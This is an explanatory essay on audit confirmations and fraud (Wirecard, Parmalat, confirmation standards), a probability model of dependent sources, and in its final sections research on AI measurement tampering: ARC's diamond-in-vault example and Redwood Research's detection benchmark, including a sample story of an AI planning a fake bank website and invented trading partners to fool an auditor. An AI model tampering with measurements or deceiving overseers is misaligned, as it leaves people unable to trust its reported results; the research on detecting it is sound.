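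An auditor who noticed that Wirecard's trustee had a link to Senjo, one of Wirecard's partners, would have had a good reason under AS 2310 to seek confirmation from someone else. But the auditor could have found the link only by comparing the names in two different files.

The cash rule might not have led EY to contact OCBC, the bank that supposedly held the money. AS 2310 refers to a "knowledgeable external source", and a trustee with a contract to hold the cash appears to qualify. An auditor could send a correctly addressed request to the trustee, receive his reply directly and believe that the requirement was met. The instruction to consider the substance of arrangements with third parties is a reason to ask the bank, since the trustee could not hold €976 million except in an account somewhere. But the auditor still has to judge whether to do so.

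AS 2310 is more helpful on the trustee's accidental denial in March 2016, because the PCAOB expects that auditors will generally examine outside information when they evaluate an exception. The trustee's second letter was outside information only in a formal sense, because it came from the same man whose first letter it contradicted.

Deloitte had less evidence to act on at Longtop. Under the PCAOB's fraud standard, an auditor who identifies a fraud risk may write to a particular person within an organisation, which could include someone at a bank's headquarters. Deloitte apparently did this only after learning that earlier replies were false.

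### The international standard

Many countries base their rules on ISA 505, the standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). For example, Australia's version, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021), conforms with it. The IAASB is now revising ISA 505. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and will decide in December whether to approve a version for public comment. If it does, consultation will open in February 2027. According to IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026), the final standard is due in the first quarter of 2028.

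The IAASB wants the revised ISA 505 to reflect new technology and reinforce auditors' scepticism. The proposals, which staff of the Australian standard-setter summarised in June 2026, resemble AS 2310 in many respects. Auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of electronic intermediaries, and under new guidance, direct access to an outside party's records would count as suitable evidence in some circumstances.

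The proposed requirement most relevant to complicit respondents would require auditors to consider any information that impairs the chosen respondent's credibility or suggests interception or alteration. Some people the board consulted thought auditors could read the current standard as requiring more evidence only once doubts arise. An auditor who reads it that way might accept a letter because it looks normal, without considering whether its author is credible. But the proposal, like the American rule, covers information the auditor "becomes aware of", so it would not guarantee a search for hidden ties.

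The IAASB's proposals are weaker than the American standard, AS 2310, on when auditors must use confirmation. In March 2026 the IAASB agreed to require auditors only to consider confirmation for certain account balances, while AS 2310 requires either confirmation or direct access for cash.

The board also plans to keep negative requests, which ask for an answer only if the respondent disagrees, but auditors could use them only under specified conditions and together with other procedures. Ireland's regulator, IAASA, went further and prohibited them in a revised national standard that applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

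Another open question is whether ISA 505 should keep its final check, in which the auditor decides whether the confirmations as a whole have produced reliable evidence. The IAASB project team considered removing this check because a planned change to a more general standard would overlap with it. One argument for keeping it was the number of "high-profile corporate failures linked to external confirmations". The Australian staff had no strong view.

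Changes to ISA 500, the general standard on audit evidence, may matter as much as those to ISA 505. Auditors have traditionally been able to accept documents as genuine unless something suggests otherwise. According to AUASB (2026), a draft from March removed a sentence that exempted auditors from considering the authenticity of every record. It also listed authenticity, credibility and bias among the qualities that can affect how reliable information is. The draft still left auditors to decide when authenticity is important enough to test.

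#### Goods in somebody else's warehouse

The same revisions have reopened a question raised by the McKesson & Robbins fraud, in which dummy Canadian suppliers confirmed stock that did not exist. After that case, the American profession required auditors to make further inquiries whenever an outside custodian held a significant amount of goods.

The draft revision of ISA 501, the international standard that covers inventory, would let an auditor rely solely on a custodian's confirmation even when the inventory is significant. According to the accompanying guidance, auditors ordinarily also inspect the goods or do other work. The international board has also agreed to explain that sole reliance depends on the level of risk and how reliable the information is. Staff at the Australian board still asked its members in June 2026 whether sole reliance was appropriate at all.

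On this point the draft requirement appears looser than the 1939 rule. A letter may well be enough for goods in a well-known public warehouse, but the Canadian suppliers show the danger of relying on one from a custodian that the auditor knows only through the client. Guidance about what auditors "ordinarily" do is also easier to set aside than a requirement.

### Private companies in the United States, and Germany after Wirecard

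AS 2310 does not cover audits of most private American companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets standards for those audits, issued a revised standard on external confirmations, SAS 150, in July 2026. The AICPA (2026) describes a new requirement to perform confirmation procedures as the most significant change. The requirement applies to cash held by third parties "unless certain conditions exist", according to Deloitte's *AICPA Releases Standard on External Confirmations* (2026). The standard also tightens the conditions for negative requests and expands the guidance on electronic replies, according to RSM's *AICPA issues new auditing standard on confirmations*. SAS 150 takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028.

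Germany responded to Wirecard mainly by changing the incentives and supervision of auditors. Most of its Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity took effect on 1 July 2021. The act ended extensions that had let one firm audit the same public-interest company for more than ten years. It also raised the caps on auditors' liability and, for audits of listed companies, removed the cap for gross negligence. BaFin, the financial regulator, took over examining listed companies' accounts from a private panel that had previously done the first review.

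These measures would affect false confirmations only indirectly. A new audit firm may ask questions that its predecessor had stopped asking, but Italy already limited audit firms to nine years when Parmalat moved its fictitious assets to a subsidiary that the old auditor could keep auditing. Unlimited liability gives a firm a stronger reason to follow up a contradictory reply, but doesn't require it to write to the bank behind a trustee. BaFin's stronger role may help more in a case like Parmalat's, where pressure from the Italian regulator led the auditor to ask Bank of America a second time.

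### Poor execution or poor design

People who have studied these failures disagree about whether auditors carried out a sound procedure badly or the procedure itself is unsuited to detecting fraud by determined managers.

Regulators have mostly blamed the way auditors carried out confirmations. The SEC found that Satyam's auditors had routinely given up control of their requests, and it punished them for that. Lenz, the accounting professor who commented on Wirecard, also stressed control over delivery. On this view, confirmation is a good test when auditors choose the right respondent, verify the address and investigate conflicting replies. Satyam and Peregrine strongly support this view, and Parmalat probably does too. In each case the real bank had accurate records, and the auditor would have received its answer if the request had been handled competently.

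The argument that confirmations are weak by design begins with collusion. If the respondent is part of the fraud, mailing the confirmation more carefully will not make the reply true. Price, Waterhouse & Co. made a similar argument after McKesson, as did EY after Wirecard. Both firms were defending their own work, but the PCAOB accepts much the same point in its fraud standard.

This defence is stronger in some cases than in others. At McKesson and Wirecard, collusion made the individual letters convincing, but the auditors could still have asked other people. Deloitte was in a harder position at Longtop, because the letters apparently came from the banks themselves. Even there, visiting the branches produced a different answer, so the weakness was relying on the written replies alone.

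In its 2009 letter to the PCAOB, the GAO warned that auditors might rely too heavily on confirmation replies, and it also opposed a presumption that auditors must use confirmations at all. An auditor who has to send a confirmation letter can treat it as a task to complete and stop looking once the reply matches. EY came close to this in its 2018 audit, when its own test failed to trace payments and it accepted the trustee's confirmation instead.

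The danger is real, but dropping the requirement would make it harder for auditors to refuse when managers ask them not to confirm an account, as happened in some of the cases that Janvrin and colleagues reviewed. AS 2310 partly addresses the GAO's concern by letting auditors access outside records directly instead of relying on a letter.

The audit firm RSM (2025), commenting on the AICPA's proposal, agreed that direct access could count as a form of confirmation and provide equally good evidence. That seems right when the bank is honest. When a bank employee may be lying, direct access should be better, if the auditor reaches the system independently and the employee cannot alter it. It has no such advantage when the counterparty is invented, because the fraudsters can put false balances on the counterparty's website as easily as in a letter.

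If auditors had carried out confirmations properly, they would therefore have stopped most of these frauds in the form they took, although some managers might have tried something else. Managers who could not use a post-office box or forged letterhead would have needed a real outsider to lie for them. They would have had to offer that person money or favours, and the person could have made a mistake or talked to prosecutors. Wirecard's trustee accidentally told EY the truth in his first reply, and Bellenhaus, who had written some of the later letters, became the prosecution's chief witness.

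## How much agreement proves when one party can influence the sources

A company that can forge its bank's letter can usually forge the bank statement too, so a match between the two may tell an auditor very little. The value of the match depends on common influence, which is one party's ability to shape several sources at once, so that their agreement is not independent. A short formula gives the size of this effect.

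### The formula

Suppose a company claims a bank balance, the claim is false, and an auditor consults *n* sources about it. Let *c* be the chance that the company controls all of them, in which case they all support the claim. Let *q* be the chance that a source outside its control agrees by mistake, for instance because a clerk signed the form without looking up the account. If uncontrolled sources make their mistakes separately, the chance that all *n* do so is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *q*ⁿ. All *n* sources therefore agree with the false claim with probability

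*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

As the auditor adds sources, *q*ⁿ shrinks towards zero but *c* stays the same, so the probability never falls below *c*.

The auditor wants to know how likely the balance is to be false given that every source has agreed, which also depends on how common false balances are. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 companies (5 per cent) claim a false balance, that sources always confirm true balances, and that *q* is 0.1.

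If no company controls its sources, all three sources wrongly confirm one false balance in a thousand, or 5 of the 5,000. They also confirm all 95,000 true balances. A balance with three confirmations then has a 5 in 95,005 chance of being false, or about 0.005 per cent.

Let *c* be 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. Of the 5,000 companies with false balances, 1,500 control all their sources and get through, and three or four others get through by chance. About 1,500 of the 96,500 balances that get through are therefore false, or 1.6 per cent. With a hundred sources for each company, the 1,500 would still get through, though no others would do so by chance.

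| Sources that agree | Chance the balance is false, *c* = 0 | Chance the balance is false, *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None consulted | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 1.6% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 1.6% |
| 3, plus 1 that the company cannot influence | 0.0005% | 0.16% |

If *p* is the chance that the balance is false before the auditor asks anyone, and *L* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ, then the chance that it is false after *n* agreements is *pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

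Adding one source outside the company's influence helps more than adding 97 within it, because the outside source would wrongly confirm only a tenth of the 1,500 controlled balances. The auditor could get about the same improvement without a fourth source by cutting *c* from 0.3 to 0.03, for example by looking up addresses independently and posting the requests personally.

By this measure, the hundred sources together provide about half as much evidence as one independent source. An independent source cuts the odds that the balance is false to a tenth of what they were. The hundred sources cut them to three-tenths, and a second cut of the same size would bring them to about a tenth.

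Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found something similar for estimates with related errors, such as several forecasts of the same quantity. A set of dependent estimates is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *ρ* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. When *ρ* is 0.5, ten estimates are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above 2.

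### Agreement that is too good to be true

Real confirmations do not always match the books, even when the books are right. Suppose each honest customer's reply has a 95 per cent chance of matching, independently of the others. An auditor who receives 60 replies should expect about three mismatches, and the chance that all 60 match is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. A company that writes all 60 replies itself can make them all match every time.

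Perfect agreement can therefore count against a claim. The earlier example used a 5 per cent chance that the customers' debts are fictitious and set *c* at 0.3. If companies with genuine debts do not tamper with the replies, the chance of fraud falls to about 1.8 per cent after two matching replies and then starts to rise. By the 24th match it is back above 5 per cent, and after 60 it is about 26 per cent. Fifty-seven matches and three ordinary mistakes would be far more reassuring than 60 matches, because a forger has no obvious reason to include mistakes.

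*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. In a biased line-up, perhaps because the suspect stands out, 90 per cent of witnesses pick him whether he is guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased and half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks below 95 per cent after three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59 per cent after ten.

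Gunn and colleagues discuss a rule of ancient Jewish law under which the Sanhedrin, a court that normally had 23 judges in capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. They show that such a rule can reduce false convictions when proceedings are occasionally biased, but warn that judges who talk to one another do not reach independent verdicts.

In the line-up example, bias is equally likely for innocent and guilty suspects, so extra agreeing witnesses can lower the probability of guilt to its starting point of 50 per cent but not below it. For an auditor, extra confirmations can lower the probability that a company's customers are genuine below its starting point, because a company with genuine customers has much less reason to forge their replies.

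In the United States, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 14*, the predecessor of *AS 2810*, lists "a greater number of responses than anticipated" among the matters that may affect an auditor's view of fraud risk. If seven customers in ten normally answer confirmation requests, ten requests should bring ten answers only about 3 per cent of the time.

Perfect agreement is weak evidence of forgery for bank balances, since an honest bank's answer should nearly always match. At a match rate of 99.9 per cent, 60 honest answers would all match 94 per cent of the time. Perfect agreement in a small sample is also weak evidence, because three honest customers all match 86 per cent of the time. Most of the frauds in the earlier sections relied on a few letters about cash, so their perfect agreement alone was not suspicious.

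A careful forger can also add harmless mistakes. The discrepancies in the figures from Wirecard's partners, for instance, never changed the total. Even honest evidence can look too perfect if audit staff record the replies only after resolving the discrepancies.

Gunn and colleagues give another exception. If a compromised source is still slightly more likely to support a true claim than a false one, confidence dips and then recovers, because enough weak evidence settles the question.

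### When backups fail together

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Two safety valves may each rarely fail, but a contractor who installs both wrongly can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is perhaps the most widely used way to calculate this risk, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

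The model takes its name from *β*, the share of one unit's failures that disable every unit at once. Suppose either of two valves can do the job. Let *λ* be the rate at which a valve develops hidden faults, and *τ* the time between inspections. The average chance that both valves are out of action when someone needs them is roughly

[(1 − *β*)*λτ*]² / 3 + *βλτ* / 2

The term before the plus sign covers separate faults in the two valves, and the term after it covers shared faults. If *λτ* is 0.02 and *β* is 0.1, separate faults contribute about 0.01 per cent and shared faults 0.1 per cent. Shared faults therefore account for about nine-tenths of the risk, although they make up only a tenth of each valve's failures. The shared term would be the same for three valves if two had to work, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every valve.

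That part of the calculation corresponds to the standalone *c* in the auditor's formula, whereas *β* is the chance that a given failure is a shared one. The auditor's equivalent of *β* is the chance that a source which wrongly agreed did so because the company controlled it. In the example with *c* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, this is 0.3 divided by 0.37, or 81 per cent. A checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives *β* values of only 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The difference is plausible because shared failures in a machine are accidental, while a company controls sources deliberately.

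Engineers reduce common-cause failures by physically separating the units or using different designs. An auditor does something similar by contacting a bank through a channel the company does not control.

Engineers also have data that auditors lack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of common-cause failures at power plants, with an average of 32.8 events a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, call this decline one of the biggest obstacles to future estimates. An auditor would find *c* even harder to estimate, because a broken pump eventually fails a test but a successful forgery may never be discovered.

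The auditor's formula also applies to computer security. Encryption software needs prime numbers, and Gunn and colleagues examine a test for them. Each round of the test accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that a non-prime passes *k* rounds should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory error, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray, can alter the program so that it accepts every number. If *p* now stands for the chance of such an error, this limit becomes *p* + (1 − *p*)4⁻ᵏ.

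The estimated value of *p* is 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a computer that has run for a month without error-correcting memory. After about 21 rounds, extra rounds barely reduce the risk, although in theory 64 rounds would meet a standard security target. Better memory reduces *p*, which extra rounds cannot do.

### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Sources can also fail together without any contact between them. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method is as reliable as promised only if the versions fail independently.

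Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. The common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates does not explain them. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when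 a computer rounds numbers.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs and said it did not make N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Using different programming languages made little difference. Shape of Code counts 426 shared failures among the Pascal programs alone, and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs, so almost all of these inputs must have caused failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues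 attribute most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson blamed the programmers' misunderstandings.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for individual programs to 131 for groups of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit across twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when the same model wrote all five.

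These experiments are more encouraging than the auditor's formula because nobody was trying to make the programs fail together. Many mistakes occurred in only one program, so the others could outvote it. A majority vote can't correct the error when all the documents were forged to support the same lie.

Past agreement does not establish independence. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires. An auditor has even less evidence, because one would expect three documents to match every year whether the company is honest or a competent forger produced them.

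### The cost of each extra lie

So far, *c* has stayed at 0.3 however many sources the auditor adds. That assumption is too pessimistic if the company has to work to control each one. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling each additional source, and any source it fails to control exposes the lie. Then *c* falls from 0.3 with one source to about 0.12 with ten, and ten agreeing sources leave a 0.6 per cent chance of a false balance instead of 1.6 per cent. Even so, the auditor would need about 22 more sources of this kind to match the effect of one that the company cannot influence.

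Forgery is difficult partly because the documents must be consistent with each other. Ten documents form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and any pair might disagree about a date or an account number. The PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 14 lists warning signs that include altered documents, photocopies where originals should exist, and large unexplained items in reconciliations. Forgers can easily leave such traces, particularly if an auditor asks for details they had not prepared.

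A forger who prints every document from one false ledger can keep them mostly consistent with little extra effort. Peregrine's owner produced false bank statements for nearly twenty years. Someone like him may have a close to 100 per cent chance of successfully forging one more document, in which case the auditor learns almost nothing by asking for it.

Accomplices are less predictable than paperwork. Suppose each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet in a given year, independently of the others. One accomplice then has a 60 per cent chance of staying silent for ten years, but five have an 8 per cent chance of all doing so. In practice their decisions are linked, because each may go to prison if another confesses. That can keep a group quiet for years, but if prosecutors offer lighter sentences for cooperation, several people may talk at once.

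Sources that a company can influence are therefore worth consulting when they involve different people with their own records. A bank employee, a customer's accounts department and a shipping company could each contradict an invented sale, so the company would have to persuade or deceive all three. It could easily falsify three reports from its own finance department. A slip also has to reach someone who acts on it, and EY failed to act when Wirecard's trustee accidentally told the truth.

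### What determines c

Most importantly, *c* depends on how much the claimant has to gain. The PCAOB's fraud standard says that three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to justify it to themselves. The stronger the incentive, the more likely they are to find a justification. A manager who faces bankruptcy if the truth comes out may be more willing to bribe a trustee than one who wants a slightly larger bonus.

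If a balance has a 5 per cent starting chance of being false and three sources all confirm it, the chance of fraud falls to 0.1 per cent when *c* is 0.02, but only to 3.1 per cent when *c* is 0.6. Strong pressure should also raise the starting chance. If that chance is 10 per cent and *c* is 0.6, the chance of fraud after three confirmations is 6.3 per cent. The same letters therefore give much less assurance about a balance that keeps a company solvent than about one that hardly matters.

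Managers are also more likely to invent a balance if they can control what the auditor sees. Suppose a hundred managers would like to invent one, but only ten have that control. If the other ninety expect to be caught and give up, every false balance comes from a manager who controls the sources, so *c* is 1. The confirmation procedure has prevented ninety frauds, but agreement no longer helps the auditor identify the remaining ten. The procedure has already lowered the starting chance that a balance is false, so an auditor who also treats the matching letters as strong evidence is counting its benefit twice.

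The formula also treats control as all or nothing, but a company may control only two of three sources, or believe it controls a source that later tells the truth. Sources that the company doesn't control may also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so *q*ⁿ can be too optimistic even when nobody is lying.

The auditor also cannot be certain that an outside source is beyond the company's influence. In the worked example, adding an outside source as the fourth reduced the chance of a false balance from 1.6 to 0.16 per cent. If a company that controls the first three sources has a 20 per cent chance of controlling the fourth, the chance of a false balance falls only to 0.44 per cent. At Wirecard, for example, the directors of two trustee firms that might have looked separate were brothers.

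## AI systems that falsify several measurements at once

Managers who want several sources to support a false claim have to forge letters or find accomplices. An AI system can learn to falsify several measurements at once without any plan to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

### The diamond in the vault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives a short version. A diamond sits in a vault, several cameras watch it, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour.

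Suppose a planning program uses those predictions to search for actions after which every camera will show the diamond in place. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but put a fake in its place or a screen in front of each camera. The predicted pictures are equally good in both cases, so they give the program no basis for choosing the actions that keep the diamond safe.

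Extra cameras help less than one might expect. If a plan fools only two of three cameras, the third shows a bad picture and the program rejects the plan. But the program still accepts plans that fool all three, along with plans that protect the diamond.

ARC proposes getting the answer from the prediction model instead of the cameras. To predict what a camera will show after someone has put a screen in front of it, the model has to take the screen into account somehow. ARC's report says that the model "knows" (ARC's quotation marks) the camera was tampered with, although no picture shows the tampering. The open problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

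Auditors can't read a finance director's thoughts, so Grant Thornton could not use them to check whether Parmalat's Bank of America account existed. AI developers can read every number inside a neural network, though they often can't tell what the numbers mean. If they could find the numbers that represent the screen, they would have evidence that does not depend on the cameras.

### What counts as measurement tampering

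Fooling every camera in the vault is measurement tampering, because it makes several measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes "messing with the sensors" more broadly, as anything that separates what people observe from the part of the world they care about.

AI systems can also earn undeserved scores without altering a measurement. A program that plays a video game may find a glitch that gives it endless points. The score counter works as designed, but the score is a poor measure of good play. In measurement tampering, the measurements would have been good enough if the system had not altered them. An overseer can fix a poor measurement by choosing a better one, but a better one may not help if the system can alter it too.

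The boundary between tampering and ordinary gaming is not always clear. One researcher who worked with the first benchmark for the problem complained that its definitions of the two were too slippery to keep apart. If a system flatters its raters, for example, one could say that it has corrupted them or that their ratings were a poor measure to begin with.

### Four datasets with staged tampering

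Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the thought experiment testable in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built thousands of examples in which they had arranged the tampering themselves, rather than training an AI system to tamper, and asked whether a detector could find it.

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never sees during training. When every measurement is positive, the example is a real positive if the good outcome happened and a fake positive if it did not. Parmalat's cash at Bank of America would be a fake positive, since the ledger, the statements and the letter all showed cash that did not exist.

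| Dataset | True answer the detector must find | Measurements | Source of the fake positives | Fakes among untrusted examples with all measurements positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Three properties of the list | Code that imitates the diamond or alters the checks | 20% |
| Generated stories | Whether a fictional AI earns its target profit | Three checks by a fictional auditor | Plans to deceive the auditor | 45% |
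| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version of the text | Other conditions that cause similar edits | 9% |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Five to ten test cases | Wrong programs that pass every test | 11% |

In the simplest examples, the diamond programs, a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and then three checks test separately for an object that is as shiny as a diamond, as hard as a diamond and labelled as one. In one fake positive, the protector alters the shininess and label checks, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, so all three checks are wrongly positive, each for a different reason.

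GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain sum by a deadline and pay it into a company account. An auditor then checks the bank's website, phones the bank, examines the transactions and contacts some of the counterparties. In one story, the AI plans a false bank website, a message leading the auditor to it, and a network of imaginary trading partners, each with a different synthetic voice. In the terms used for the accounting cases, the website and message are a diverted request, and the trading partners are invented counterparties.

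Roger and colleagues made the stories harder to classify by including honest profits that sound suspicious and outsiders who try to make a successful AI look like a failure, so a detector that reacted to any mention of hacking would often be wrong. But the stories end before anyone carries out the plan. GPT-4 judged both what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be there, so the "true" answer is one model's opinion about a fictional outcome.

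The function dataset is the closest to ordinary software work, but it doesn't fit the definition of tampering well. A program that should add two numbers might double the first one instead, and pass because both tests happen to use equal numbers. The tests were too weak to find the mistake, but nobody interfered with them. The accounting equivalent is a bank clerk who signs a confirmation without checking the balance.

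### The trusted examples

Each dataset has a small set of trusted examples with no tampering, so their measurements are always correct. The rest are untrusted, and the detector isn't told which of their measurements are false. The trusted diamond programs use only 29 simple kinds of action, while the untrusted ones also use 76 harder kinds. Trusted stories are in very simple English, and trusted functions have at most four lines.

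The trusted examples represent cases that people understand well enough to be sure of. Roger and colleagues suggest that a developer might get such cases by first training a system to imitate people, whose actions other people can follow. Later training on outcomes may lead the system to act in ways nobody can follow, and tampering could begin then.

This arrangement has a weakness, because the trusted cases differ from the others in more than their honesty. An auditor who had verified the cash of a hundred village shops would know what genuine bank letters look like for such shops, but might find every letter suspicious, or none, when auditing a multinational with Cayman subsidiaries. A detector trained only on short, simple examples could misjudge long, complicated ones in the same way.

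### How the detectors work

Most of the methods start from a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the measurements from the text. The model should predict "all positive" for both real and fake positives, so its prediction is of little direct use. The researchers hoped the model would process the two kinds differently while computing that prediction, and they tested this by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input.

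The simplest comparison methods did not use a separate probe. In one, a model was trained only on the trusted examples, in the hope that it would learn to recognise the diamond instead of the positive measurements. The two always coincide in those examples, so nothing in the data favours one over the other. Another method used the measurement predictor's confidence, in the hope that it would be lower when something odd had produced a positive result.

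A slightly more elaborate method freezes the measurement predictor and trains only a new probe on the trusted examples. It has the same weakness, since the probe can learn to detect positive measurements.

*Probing for evidence of tampering* relies on failed tampering attempts. If two checks find a diamond and the third does not, something has gone wrong. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. The diamond training data had about 3,000 inconsistent programs and 5,000 trusted ones. An auditor might similarly study forged letters with obvious mistakes, hoping to find signs of forgery that also appear in letters without such mistakes.

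The "dirtiness" probe is trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, with no labels showing which are fake. The probe can still work if the fakes are generally stranger than the real ones, but it could also mistake an unusual, honest success for a fake.

Probing after concept erasure removes the misleading information before training a probe. The model's internal state for each example is a long list of numbers, which defines a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for examples with all measurements positive, averaged the points for the other examples, and erased the direction that separates the two averages. They then trained a probe on the trusted examples, hoping that without the erased information it would have to use the true answer.

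The last method, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the whole model to predict each measurement on all the examples. It also trains a combined prediction of whether every measurement is positive, but leaves out the untrusted examples where they all are. The model is therefore never trained to make the combined prediction "yes" when tampering succeeds. If it normally reaches that answer by working out whether the diamond is there, the combined prediction may still depend on the diamond.

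### What the detectors achieved

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. For an upper bound, they trained other detectors on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

| Dataset | Best result without the true answers | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
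| Diamond in a vault | Several methods clearly beat the baselines | Disputed within the paper itself |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering did best | Well short of an almost perfect ceiling |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering did best | Well short |
| Function correctness | Nothing beat the simplest baselines | A large gap |

In one set of tests on the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe scored 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89. The paper reports in its results section that no method came close to the ceiling on this data, but in its summary table and discussion that the best methods nearly matched it. The improvement over the baselines is clear either way.

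A developer cannot tell from a pairwise score which examples to reject. Roger and colleagues therefore modelled the detector's scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real positives, and chose a cut-off meant to let through 5 per cent of the fakes. One probe actually let through 3.8 per cent and the other 3.5 per cent. The diamond training data contained about 2,000 fakes and 8,000 real positives. If 3.8 per cent of the fakes and three-quarters of the real positives passed, the share of fakes would fall from 20 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The filter would be useful, but it would also discard 2,000 real positives.

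On the stories, some probes trained on the trusted examples did worse than chance, tending to rate the fakes higher. Apparently, a feature that indicated success in the simple stories indicated deception in the complicated ones. Training a detector on cases known to be honest can therefore hurt its accuracy as well as improve it.

Roger and colleagues found a weakness in the most successful method when they added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The passage made failed deceptions easy to recognise, and the probe stopped working on successful ones. It had probably learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something, which doesn't help catch deceptions the auditor misses. Training a whole model on the evidence, instead of only a probe, worked much better, with scores of 0.9 to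 0.95 in some variants.

It is also unclear how much the diamond detectors relied on understanding the code. Their scores barely changed when the researchers replaced Python keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters. The researchers took this as a hint that the models mostly used patterns in the data that had little to do with knowing Python. But the detectors did about as well on kinds of action absent from training, so they had not simply memorised a list of tricks.

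The scores also depend on the data including failed tampering attempts that the methods can learn from. The methods did worst on the text and function datasets, which contain no strong evidence of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the poor results reflected a real weakness of the methods or an unrealistic feature of the data.

### Two classifiers that disagree

Later work has reused the benchmark, but the reviewer who objected to its definitions was also disappointed that so few researchers had used it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tested a different approach on the diamond programs and the stories.

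Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers at once. Both must classify the trusted examples correctly, but they must confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns to detect the diamond and the other positive measurements, since both rules are natural and fit the trusted data equally well. An example on which they disagree is then a suspected fake.

Probing for evidence of tampering was still the best method, with average scores of 0.985 on the diamond programs and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond programs and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. Daniels and colleagues give 2023 scores of 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probing method, but they warn against comparing the two sets of results. They suspect that small differences in how the underlying models were trained explain the gap, so the higher scores are not good evidence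 of progress.

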